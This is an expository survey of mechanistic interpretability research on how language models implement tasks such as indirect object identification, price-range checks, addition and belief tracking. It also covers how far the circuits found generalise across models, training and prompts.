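Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Each prompt instructed the model to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly. One obvious algorithm checks separately whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and outputs yes if both are true.

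To check whether Alpaca works this way, the researchers swapped the result of one test between two prompts. For example, the first prompt might have a range of $2 to $7 and a price of $8, and the second a range of $4 to $9 and a price of $3. The right answer to both is "no". But if the model runs the two tests, moving "below the upper bound" from the second prompt into the first should change its answer to "yes", because $8 is already above the lower bound of $2. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

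Wu and colleagues did not know where in the model's activations the result of a test might be, so they searched for it with an extension of distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and colleagues later used to look for the position signal in GPT-2 small. The extension re-expresses the 4,096 numbers at one token position along new axes and assigns a block of those axes to each variable. Gradient descent then adjusts the axes and the width of each block until swapping the blocks has the predicted effect as often as possible. Each variable needed only 5 to 10% of the axes.

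The researchers tried four algorithms, each of which would do the task perfectly. The table shows the highest accuracy for each at any layer and position, alongside the approximate accuracy with random axes.

| Hypothesised algorithm | Accuracy | With random axes |
|---|---|---|
| Test the lower bound, tracking only that result | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Test both bounds, tracking both results | 0.86 | 0.50 |
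| Compare the price's distance from the midpoint with half the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Treat the range as a single variable | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two versions with boundary tests are compatible, since one tracks fewer variables than the other. Both reach the model's own accuracy of 85%, roughly the most such a search can be expected to achieve. The other two versions do only slightly better than random axes.

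A search with millions of adjustable numbers could find a pattern that isn't there. When the researchers ran it on a LLaMA model with random weights, the alignment it found scored up to 0.69, about what always guessing the more common answer would give, but scored zero whenever they changed the prompts. The alignment found in Alpaca still scored well on changed prompts. After training on a range of $5.49 to $8.49, it scored 0.95 on a range of $2.51 to $5.51. It scored 0.83 both when the prompt began with irrelevant text and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

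This is good evidence that Alpaca represents the results of the two tests and uses them. It doesn't explain how the model compares two prices, the step that turned out to be a sum of overlapping patterns in Greater-Than. The method can also only confirm an algorithm that someone has thought of, and a high score doesn't rule out others that fit equally well.

### Arithmetic by heuristics or trigonometry

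Children learn a short algorithm for addition at school, but a model might add in some other way. Nikankin and colleagues called the arithmetic neurons described earlier a "bag of heuristics". They studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on all four basic arithmetic operations. In Llama3-8B, a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers kept 96% of the model's performance.

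Some of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found respond to both numbers and directly raise the logits of plausible answers. Others respond to only one number, for example when it is even, and often pass this information to later layers. To test these labels, they switched off all the neurons with a given label. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the label, and by less on other problems. They also found that switching off the neurons whose labels fitted a particular problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of heuristic neurons whose labels didn't fit.

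The labels were less useful for explaining mistakes. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had a larger number of relevant neurons on average than those it got right, and the neurons supported the right answer only slightly less. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), earlier studies found that removing such neurons severely damages arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively intact. So the neurons are fairly specific to arithmetic, whether or not "heuristics" is the best description of them.

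Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a very different description of much the same models. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that each model represents a number a roughly as a fixed matrix applied to

[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry increases linearly with a. Each cosine and sine pair places a on a circle, where positions repeat every T numbers. On the circle for T = 10, for instance, 4, 14 and 24 share a position because they share a last digit. Together, the line and circles form a kind of helix.

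To add two numbers, a model could rotate around each circle like the hand of a clock. On the circle for T = 10, the number 8 is 8/10 of a turn from zero. To add 6, the hand would move another 6/10 of a turn to 14/10, which is the same position as 4/10, so the last digit of 8 + 6 is 4. The circle for T = 100 gives the rough size of the answer, and the others help to separate neighbouring numbers.

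Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by activation patching. In GPT-J, restoring the model's real activations for one of the two numbers raised the logit of the right sum by 8.34. Restoring only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. They then traced the addition through GPT-J:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the final token.
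2. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix of the sum.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few late heads convert that helix into the logit of the answer.

Twenty of the model's 448 heads reproduced 84% of the effect of patching all of them, and about 1% of its neurons were enough for it to answer 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly three quarters of its performance with the real inputs.

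The gap in this account is in step 2, where the addition happens. Turning a clock hand by the right amount requires something like

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the model doing this calculation. They know what goes into these layers and what comes out, but not how one becomes the other. The helix also fits some other tasks less well, such as multiplying by 1.5, and the helix of the sum had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

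The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 can be described as following a heuristic or as responding to one part of a wave that repeats every 10 numbers. Much of the difference is therefore whether neurons are described one by one or by what they represent together. However, Nikankin and colleagues regard such waves as only part of the mechanism, and they studied more operations and larger numbers. The accounts still disagree about whether addition has steps that depend on earlier ones. If the model first builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it, addition does have such steps, and "a bag of heuristics" is an inaccurate description.

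*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) supports the ordered picture, at least for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers found that when the model is asked, for example, which month comes six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into "February". When they patched the model's representation of the sum from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, it tended to answer "February". Patching in the other direction made it output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Even on month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching recovered the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

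Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. The neurons form separate groups, each of which computes the sum for a circle with a different period. The same neurons work for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. This connects the two earlier accounts, since a small set of neurons with simple response patterns together computes the sums on the circles. However, the researchers had to scale the circles up tenfold to steer the model's answers reliably, which suggests that these features alone may not fully control the output.

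How a model adds may also depend on details of its training. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models trained from scratch on addition reliably develop circular representations when the answer takes several tokens. When the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) affects which one the model learns. The models in both disputed studies read whole numbers as single tokens, so neither account should be expected to hold for a model that reads digit by digit.

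### Tracking who believes what

The most convincing algorithm found so far in a very large open model tracks what characters in a story believe. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains, unless the story states that Bob can see what Carla does. It got about 95% right on stories with no information about who could see whom, and 92% on stories that included it. Most of the smaller models they tried did much worse.

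Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism a lookback and compare it to a pointer in a computer program, which holds the location of data instead of the data itself. The model makes two copies of some reference information. It stores one copy, the address, at an earlier token beside information that may be needed later, and the other, the pointer, at a later token. When the pointer's query matches the address's key, an attention head copies the information beside the address to the later token.

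In these stories, the reference information is the order in which things appear. The model answers the question about Carla and the cup as follows:

1. It marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup (both "second") beside the mark for the drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their marks to the final token.
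4. These match the marks stored at "coffee", so it retrieves the drink's mark, "second".
5. It uses this mark to find the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

These steps are useful because the model processes the story before the question appears. Storing addresses beside any detail that might matter lets it look up the answer later.

The researchers tested the algorithm with a second story that puts Carla and her cup first and fills the cup with tea. If the model uses the algorithm, then at some stage it should hold only the mark "first" at the final token, and not yet the word "tea". Patching that stage into the original story should produce "beer", the first drink there, even though "beer" is the wrong answer to both stories. The researchers got this result when they patched any layer from 34 to 52. From layer 56 on, the same patch produced "tea" in all 80 test cases, because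 by then the model had retrieved the word itself.

The researchers also predicted that one patch would have no effect. Changing the marks on the people and containers in the story should change both the pointer and the address, so the two would still match and the answer would stay the same. If the researchers held the information at the drinks fixed, only the pointer would change, and the model should pick the other drink. Both predictions held. This pattern is hard to explain as the product of a loose collection of associations.

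When the story says Bob can see Carla, the model uses another lookback to bring in what Carla knows. Patching only the sentence about seeing worked up to layer 23, and patching only the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to patch both, as they would if a pointer in one had to match an address in the other. They could not establish exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

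The same experiments gave matching results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, though there the researchers patched whole residual vectors without narrowing them down to a few dimensions. Passing along a position instead of a word resembles what the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues hoped for this kind of recurrence when they compared their study to work on model organisms.

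This account identifies the algorithm's variables more clearly than the components that compute them. Prakash and colleagues looked for the heads involved by comparing each head's weights with the relevant dimensions, but didn't test a list of heads as Wang and colleagues had. The task was also tidier than the phrase "theory of mind" suggests. The stories came from four templates, the prompt stated the rules for what a character can believe, and the experiments used only questions the model had answered correctly. With three characters, Qwen used the same mechanism when the story left out who could see whom, but none of the three models consistently solved the version that included this information.

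The researchers found preliminary signs of the same mechanism on BigToM, a published benchmark with more varied stories. But different dimensions carried the information, so the algorithm may generalise to new text even when its exact location changes.

### Written reasoning and ordinary text

Current models often write out many steps before they answer, and each step depends on the text they have already written. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied this in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, using logic puzzles in which a model has to derive new facts from given facts and rules. They found that models with 4 billion parameters or more, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were least certain when deciding which fact to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply.

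For each decision, patching about 3% of the attention heads into a corrupted run restored most of the correct behaviour, and corrupting those heads largely removed it. Switching them off also sharply reduced accuracy on two existing logic benchmarks, although the models still wrote in the correct format. So even within a long chain of reasoning, individual choices can depend on a small part of the model. But the heads that read the facts and rules were more spread out, and those that reflected the overall strategy, such as the order in which to explore the facts, had weaker and less consistent effects. Nguyen and colleagues therefore explain individual reasoning steps better than they explain the model's overall strategy.

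A less tidy task can be hard to explain even in a small model. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) examined 100 questions that require two facts, such as where a person was born and what the capital of that country is, in GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters. In the early layers, the MLPs mattered far more than the heads. A second cluster of MLP layers, around layers 17 to 22, may combine the facts, and both heads and MLP layers contributed strongly near the end. These results show which parts of the model matter, but not what operations they perform. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) concludes that research on multi-step reasoning still relies heavily on toy models and artificial data. It treats as an open question whether models trained to reason without writing out the steps still carry them out internally or learn statistical shortcuts.

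For ordinary text, researchers mostly use attribution graphs, which map how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a search through 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, using Google's Gemma-2-2B. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated the graphs, and the researchers inspected the ten most promising and found two interesting. In one, the model predicted "Fork" after "the highway begins to follow the North", and many of the active features concerned rivers, though the passage hadn't mentioned water. When allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The search looked for interesting graphs, not every graph that someone could explain, so two in 1,000 isn't a success rate. But each result explains only one word in one passage, much less than a circuit that covers a whole class of sentences.

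Other studies of realistic text give up some detail to cover more text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses graphs over whole turns of a conversation to find which paragraph of a model's instructions mattered for a reply. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses graphs to trace errors on realistic benchmarks. In one case, a model should have begun its reply with an opening bracket but wrote "First", and the graph showed the layers where each option gained support. Both methods can help locate the source of a behaviour, but neither identifies an algorithm.

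By late 2026, nobody had identified a procedure like the one for IOI that explains how a model writes an essay, a long proof or a computer program. Nor had anyone done so for the part of multiple choice that Lieberum and colleagues set aside, in which a model recalls what it knows about a subject and recognises the right answer. Researchers have traced addition and some planning of rhymes in Anthropic's Claude, but only on individual prompts.

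One obstacle is that the methods need pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect and lead to different answers. Such pairs are easy to write for names, prices and drinks, but Prakash and colleagues found them difficult to write even for the short stories in BigToM. In one story, someone opens a gate and the water released causes a flood. If the gate stays closed, the rest of the story no longer makes sense.

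## The same task in other models, from 2024

From 2024, researchers tested whether different models do the same task in the same way by keeping the task fixed, usually IOI, and changing the model. Studies of Chinchilla, Alpaca and Llama can't settle this because they changed both the model and the task. Whether researchers found "the same circuit" depends on whether the phrase means heads at the same positions (such as head 9.9 in both models), the same kinds of head (such as name movers) at any position, or the same algorithm, with the same steps in the same order.

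### What counts as the same circuit

Heads with the same function in different models need not be in the same positions. Swapping all the weights of heads 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small would leave every prediction unchanged, because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads. A head's number within its layer is therefore arbitrary, but its layer is not.

Even the layer containing the heads that matter for a task can differ between two copies of the same model. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and other chance elements of training. The model had to recall a codeword from earlier in the text. In one copy, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. A second copy relied partly on four heads in its last two layers, but removing the heads at those positions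 from the first copy changed almost nothing.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which circuits in different models can correspond:

- function, or what the components do
- position, such as how deep in the network they are
- development, or when in training they appear
- relations, or how they interact with other components
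- configuration, or which region of the space of possible weights they occupy

Trott regards function as the minimum and the others as additional ways to compare circuits. On this view, claiming that two models have the same kinds of head requires comparing only function, but claiming that they run the same algorithm also requires comparing relations, meaning which heads feed into which. Trott's post *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* compares the problem to neuroscience, where researchers can group cells by their connections, development or firing rate even though every brain is unique.

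To try the scheme out, Trott chose one of the simplest kinds of head, the previous token head, and one of the narrowest comparisons. The models came from Pythia, a suite of open models of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data. Trott took nine seeds of each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and gave them sentences from ten English stories. The score of a head h on a sentence of n tokens is its average attention to the previous token,

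R_h = (1/(n − 1)) · Σᵢ A_h(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the token before it.

Such heads appeared at about the same point in training across models. In nearly all of them, the highest score began to rise after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, though the rise was somewhat earlier and steeper in larger models. The score curves over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The heads' location varied more. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

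Trott measured only attention, without removing any heads, so the test doesn't show that these heads do the same job, or any job. It also compares models with the same design and data. If previous token heads had differed widely even among such similar models, whole circuits would have been unlikely to match.

### The IOI circuit during training

EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model over 300 billion tokens of training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues used these checkpoints to track circuits through training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They chose four tasks that small models can do: IOI, Greater-Than, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, and matching a verb to a singular or plural subject.

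Tigges and colleagues scored every connection at each checkpoint using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. They then looked for the smallest set of top-scoring connections, up to 5% of the model's total, that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance when every other connection carried its activity from a prompt with a different answer. The 80% threshold tests only faithfulness, and they concede that they can't guarantee the circuits are complete.

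The 70-million-parameter model never learned IOI. In the other models, name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model's improvement on the task. The set of heads acting as name movers later changed. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. The model's performance stayed roughly the same throughout.

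If the heads change, the algorithm might change too. Tigges and colleagues checked this for IOI by working backwards with path patching, as in the 2022 study. At each of three stages they calculated

share = (total absolute effect of the expected kinds of head) / (total absolute effect of all heads)

1. For the effect on the output, the expected heads are name movers and copy suppression heads.
2. For the effect on the name movers, they are S-inhibition heads.
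3. For the effect on the S-inhibition heads, they are induction and duplicate token heads.

Suppose name movers change the logit difference by 2.0 in total, copy suppression heads by 0.8 and all other heads by 0.7. The first share is then 2.8/3.5, or 80%. If the model switched to another method, other kinds of heads should take over some of the effect, and at least one share should fall.

Once the circuit had formed, none of the shares changed dramatically in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The first stayed above 70%, and the others were generally above 50%. This is the best evidence that the IOI algorithm persists even when the heads that run it change, and that it appears in models of widely different sizes.

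The measure is fairly loose, though. A share of 50% means that unclassified heads account for the other half of the effect at that stage. A head needed a copy score above only 10% to count as a name mover, whereas the name movers in GPT-2 small scored over 95%. Early heads needed only an above-average score for induction or duplicate detection, followed by a check of their attention patterns. All three shares could also stay high even if the heads changed what they pass on, for example by relying more on the name and less on the position.

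The circuits also differ in some details. Copy suppression works against the right answer in GPT-2 small but helps in Pythia. This is because Pythia already strongly predicts both names when the copy suppression heads act, and the heads suppress the name that occurs more often. Pythia-160M uses no duplicate token heads, although the larger models do.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.72 for IOI and 0.9 for Greater-Than. Tigges and colleagues think this is because more heads share each role in a larger model. The description of the algorithm needn't get longer, but there are more heads to find and list.

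All these models share one design and one set of training data. Tigges and colleagues say they can't tell whether the result is specific to Pythia, and they think results may well differ on harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution.

### Three families, three results

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, two models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only 8 of 64 alternative MLP blocks per layer, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for any one token.

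Xu picked out heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages and counted how often IO was still the model's top prediction. For name movers and S-inhibition heads, Xu removed the five strongest candidates. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
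| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The heads whose removal did the most damage were previous token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. Xu concludes that it makes no sense to ask for "the circuit" behind an ability at this scale, since each model needs its own analysis.

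That claim is stronger than the table supports, partly because of the choice of measure. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference, the measure used in 2022, from 3.95 to 0.95. By that measure, the heads matter a great deal there. They also matter in the other two models, so the three look more alike than different on this point.

Another reason is self-repair, in which other heads compensate for those removed. Xu treats the Pythia name movers as bystanders because removing them slightly improved accuracy. By the same reasoning, the name movers in GPT-2 small would hardly matter either. But when Tigges and colleagues used path patching on Pythia models of similar size, they traced over 70% of the direct effect to name movers and copy suppression heads. The late heads also seem to matter in Xu's own data. Removing Pythia's name movers and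 S-inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name on average.

The labels are also imprecise. Xu's study defines an S-inhibition head as any head that attends mainly to the subject from the final token. In GPT-2 small, such heads steer the name movers. Xu describes those in OLMo as lowering the subject's logit, which sounds more like copy suppression. Two models could match in the table and still work differently, or differ in the table because the same kind of head was labelled differently.

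The result for Pythia's previous token heads is harder to dismiss. The 2022 circuit includes such heads, but they work by passing information to the induction heads, and removing Pythia's induction heads lowered performance by only 1 point. Removing the previous token heads did no damage on Greater-Than, so the removal hadn't simply broken the model. Pythia 1B may well use information about neighbouring tokens in a way that the GPT-2 small account doesn't include. Xu repeated the comparison with randomly chosen heads ten times for name movers and S-inhibition heads, but didn't report this check for the previous token heads, whose removal had the largest effect.

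Xu ran the same kind of test on three more tasks. These were Greater-Than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. The pattern differed between models each time:

- On Greater-Than, Pythia lost 69 points when Xu removed five heads that attend to the start year. No removal changed OLMo's accuracy much, though its preference for valid years weakened.
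- On sequences, removing previous token heads cost OLMoE 58 points, compared with 2 for the heads chosen specifically for the task.
- On the city task, removing five heads that attend to the right city raised Pythia's accuracy by 37 points, from 49% to 86%.

Xu reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share both the same leading kind of head and the same effect size. This claim depends largely on effect size, because previous token heads lead in five of the 12, including three of the four tasks in OLMoE. Xu suggests that many abilities in mixture-of-experts models rely on these heads, but has tested only one such model.

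It is also unclear what causes the differences. Xu used one trained copy of each model, and the experiment with six seeds shows that even copies of the same model can differ in where they do a task. Finding out whether design and data are responsible would require several copies of each model.

### Did GPT-2 small fail the task?

Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't do IOI. It ranked IO above S on only 57% of prompts, barely better than guessing, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3%. If the lower figure were right, GPT-2 small would barely have the ability that the field's best-known circuit is meant to explain.

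Neither the prompts nor the measure explains the gap. Xu used 500 sentences of the Mary type, half in each name order, with nearly the same wording as one of the 2022 templates. Both figures measure how often the logit of IO exceeds that of S.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi report a third figure, 79.7% on 300 prompts, with a range of 79.7% to 85.7% over five sets of prompts. They counted any next word other than IO as an error, and this stricter measure can explain much of the difference from 99.3%. OLMoE shows a similar gap in Xu's study, scoring 58.6% on the stricter measure and 99.6% on the looser one. But GPT-2 scored only 13% in Xu's study on nearly the same strict measure, so the choice of measure can't explain why the two studies differ.

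The most likely explanation is that Xu tested a different model. Xu's companion paper describes its "GPT-2 124M" as a model with the same layout as GPT-2 small, trained with the public nanoGPT code on FineWeb-10B, a dataset of 10 billion tokens. That study didn't use OpenAI's weights. Xu's IOI paper doesn't state which weights it used, so this is an inference, but it fits the other evidence. Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads, learns IOI. Related models acquire name movers after 2 to 8 billion tokens, so a model trained on a dataset of this size may have stopped training before its circuit fully formed.

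If that is right, the 57% figure isn't evidence about the model that Wang and colleagues studied, and Xu's remark that models this small can't do the task loses support. This would also be a small example of the larger problem, because two models with the same layout, and in effect the same name, may not have the same abilities, let alone the same circuit.

### One removal in Qwen, several in Pythia

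Circuits grow in larger Pythia models, which suggests that bigger models are harder to explain. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of the attention heads matters more than size. In GPT-2 and Pythia, each head computes its own queries, keys and values, where the values are the information it copies. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models use grouped query attention, in which several heads compute separate queries but share one set of keys and values to save memory.

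Venkatesh removed heads from three models of each family, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to reduce the logit difference on IOI by 80%.

| Model | Logit difference | Layer of most important head | Removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 8 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 12 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 16 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 23 | 1 |
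| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |

In the two smaller Qwen models, one removal made the model prefer the wrong name on average. Venkatesh concludes that grouped query attention concentrates the circuit in one or two heads. Venkatesh also concludes that many large models may be easier to study than people assume, because most use this design or a similar one.

However, a model that breaks easily need not have a simple circuit, because a component can be necessary without containing the whole mechanism. Two of the three bottlenecks in Qwen are in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer reads its output, so removing a head there may disrupt the computation in all of them. Xu saw this in OLMo, where removing five random heads from layer 0 lowered performance on the sequence task by an average of 57.5 points.

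In the same two Qwen models, Venkatesh found that a single removal in layer 0 also destroyed the recall of facts such as the capital of France, with accuracy falling by 97% and 93%. Naming a capital has little in common with choosing between two names in a sentence, so damage to general processing is a more natural explanation than two circuits that happen to be in the same place. As a control, Venkatesh removed random heads from the middle layers and found no damage. This shows that not every removal breaks the model, but a fair comparison would have used other heads in layer 0.

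The count also favours Qwen, because removing one set of shared values disables every head that uses it. That is six heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven in the other two, compared with the two to five heads that Venkatesh removed from Pythia.

The bottleneck in the smallest Qwen model is the most promising candidate for a name mover. It is in the last of 24 layers, where a head that copies names would make sense and where damage to early processing can't explain the bottleneck. But Venkatesh didn't examine what these heads do, so nobody knows whether they are name movers.

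Venkatesh's baseline logit differences are also oddly small. The difference of 0.41 in Pythia-1.4B makes IO only 1.5 times as probable as S, whereas Xu measured 4.00 in the smaller Pythia 1B, which makes IO about 55 times as probable. Venkatesh took sentences from a public collection and doesn't explain why the preference is so weak. In Pythia-1.4B, a drop of about 0.33 is enough to remove 80% of the difference.

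Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and that isolating the effect of grouped query attention would require matched models with and without it. The experiment shows that some Qwen models depend heavily on a few components, but not how those models do IOI or whether their method is simpler.

### Different algorithms for the same sums

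It has been hard to tell whether two language models use different algorithms, because the studies measured different things. Researchers can tell whether they do in small networks trained on a single task. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 10 = 6 on a 12-hour clock.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed that networks can learn at least two algorithms for this task. Both start by placing each number on a circle. The Clock algorithm then adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that language models also add the angles.

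The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two points. On a clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6. The midpoint between 8 and 10 lies towards 9, on the opposite side, but on the same line through the centre. Every pair with the same sum falls on one such line, so the network can read off the answer from the line, rather as if it were identifying a cut across a pizza. In symbols, for two angles x and y,

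½ (cos x + cos y, sin x + sin y) = cos((x − y)/2) · (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2))

The last bracket gives the direction of the line and depends only on the sum. The factor in front gives the distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers lie opposite each other, like 12 and 6. The network can avoid this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently, since a pair opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

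This weakness also shows which algorithm a network uses. Among pairs with the same sum, a Pizza network's confidence varies with the distance between the two numbers, while a Clock network's stays about the same. Zhong and colleagues found that networks with ordinary attention tended to learn Clock, and networks forced to attend equally to both numbers tended to learn Pizza. Small changes in settings or initial weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran several imperfect versions in parallel.

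Identical answers are therefore poor evidence of identical algorithms, even in networks trained on the same data. IOI can also be solved in more than one way. Adhikari (2025) trained small attention-only transformers on a symbolic version of the task and found that a single layer with two heads could solve it perfectly. The bare task therefore does not require the procedure used by GPT-2 small, which passes information through several layers of heads in turn.

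These toy networks learned only one task, however. A language model learns IOI as a by-product of predicting ordinary text, and its solution relies partly on heads that are useful for many other tasks, such as induction heads. This may leave fewer possible solutions than a toy network has. That would explain why the same kinds of head appear in both GPT-2 and Pythia, but the heads could still be connected differently in a model from another family.

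## The same task with other prompts, from 2024

A circuit can also fail to generalise to other prompts within the same model. Wang and colleagues found and tested their circuit on 15 templates, so its 26 heads might explain how GPT-2 small works out who receives something, or only how it completes sentences built on those templates. To find out, researchers kept the task but changed the number of repetitions, the order of the names, the wording and eventually the language.

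### Repeating both names

Wang and colleagues had tested sentences that repeat both names, which the three-step rule can't handle, but they tested them only on the full model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also tested the circuit alone. In one of their prompts, John and Mary go to the store, Mary is happy, and John gives a drink to someone. A second version added "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary, the right answer, occurred three times and John, the subject, only twice. If the model suppresses the most frequent name, it should now answer "John". The table shows the mean logit difference on 200 prompts of each kind.

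| Prompts | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Right answer occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Right answer occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model gets worse with each repetition but still prefers the right name. A logit difference of 2.12 makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John". The circuit barely gets worse. It outperforms the model, and by the widest margin on the sentences where the rule should give the wrong answer.

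Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test a circuit. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary", because each repeats an earlier name. But the 2022 circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2, the second "John". To run the circuit alone, researchers replace these heads' outputs at every other position, including the second "Mary", with averages from sentences in which no name is repeated. "John" is then the only name that still looks repeated, so head 8.6 attends mostly to it and the name movers copy "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking and describe it as a by-product of the test that doesn't occur in the full model.

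The circuit's success on these sentences is therefore no evidence that it describes the model correctly. S2 is by definition the position of the subject, so limiting the circuit to detecting repetitions there supplies the answer in advance. This makes no visible difference on ordinary IOI sentences, where the subject is the only repeated name, so the 2022 tests could not have revealed it.

The heads generalised better. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the two kinds of altered prompt, they found all the heads of the 2022 circuit again. The new circuits shared 92% and 85% of their connections with the old one, and the added connections came from the extra words. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair as a claim about which heads take part. But neither the three-step rule nor S2 hacking explains why the full model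 prefers "Mary" when both names are repeated.

### Failures that an average hides

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its average over many sentences. In a search for the worst cases instead, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, examined the published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and docstrings. They ran each circuit with everything outside it set to its activity on a corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. They did this for a million pairs of original and corrupted prompts per task. These are the results when the two prompts in a pair differed as little as in the original studies, so that in IOI only the names changed:

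| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the full model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gives that word a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean a probability of about 1 in 7,000.

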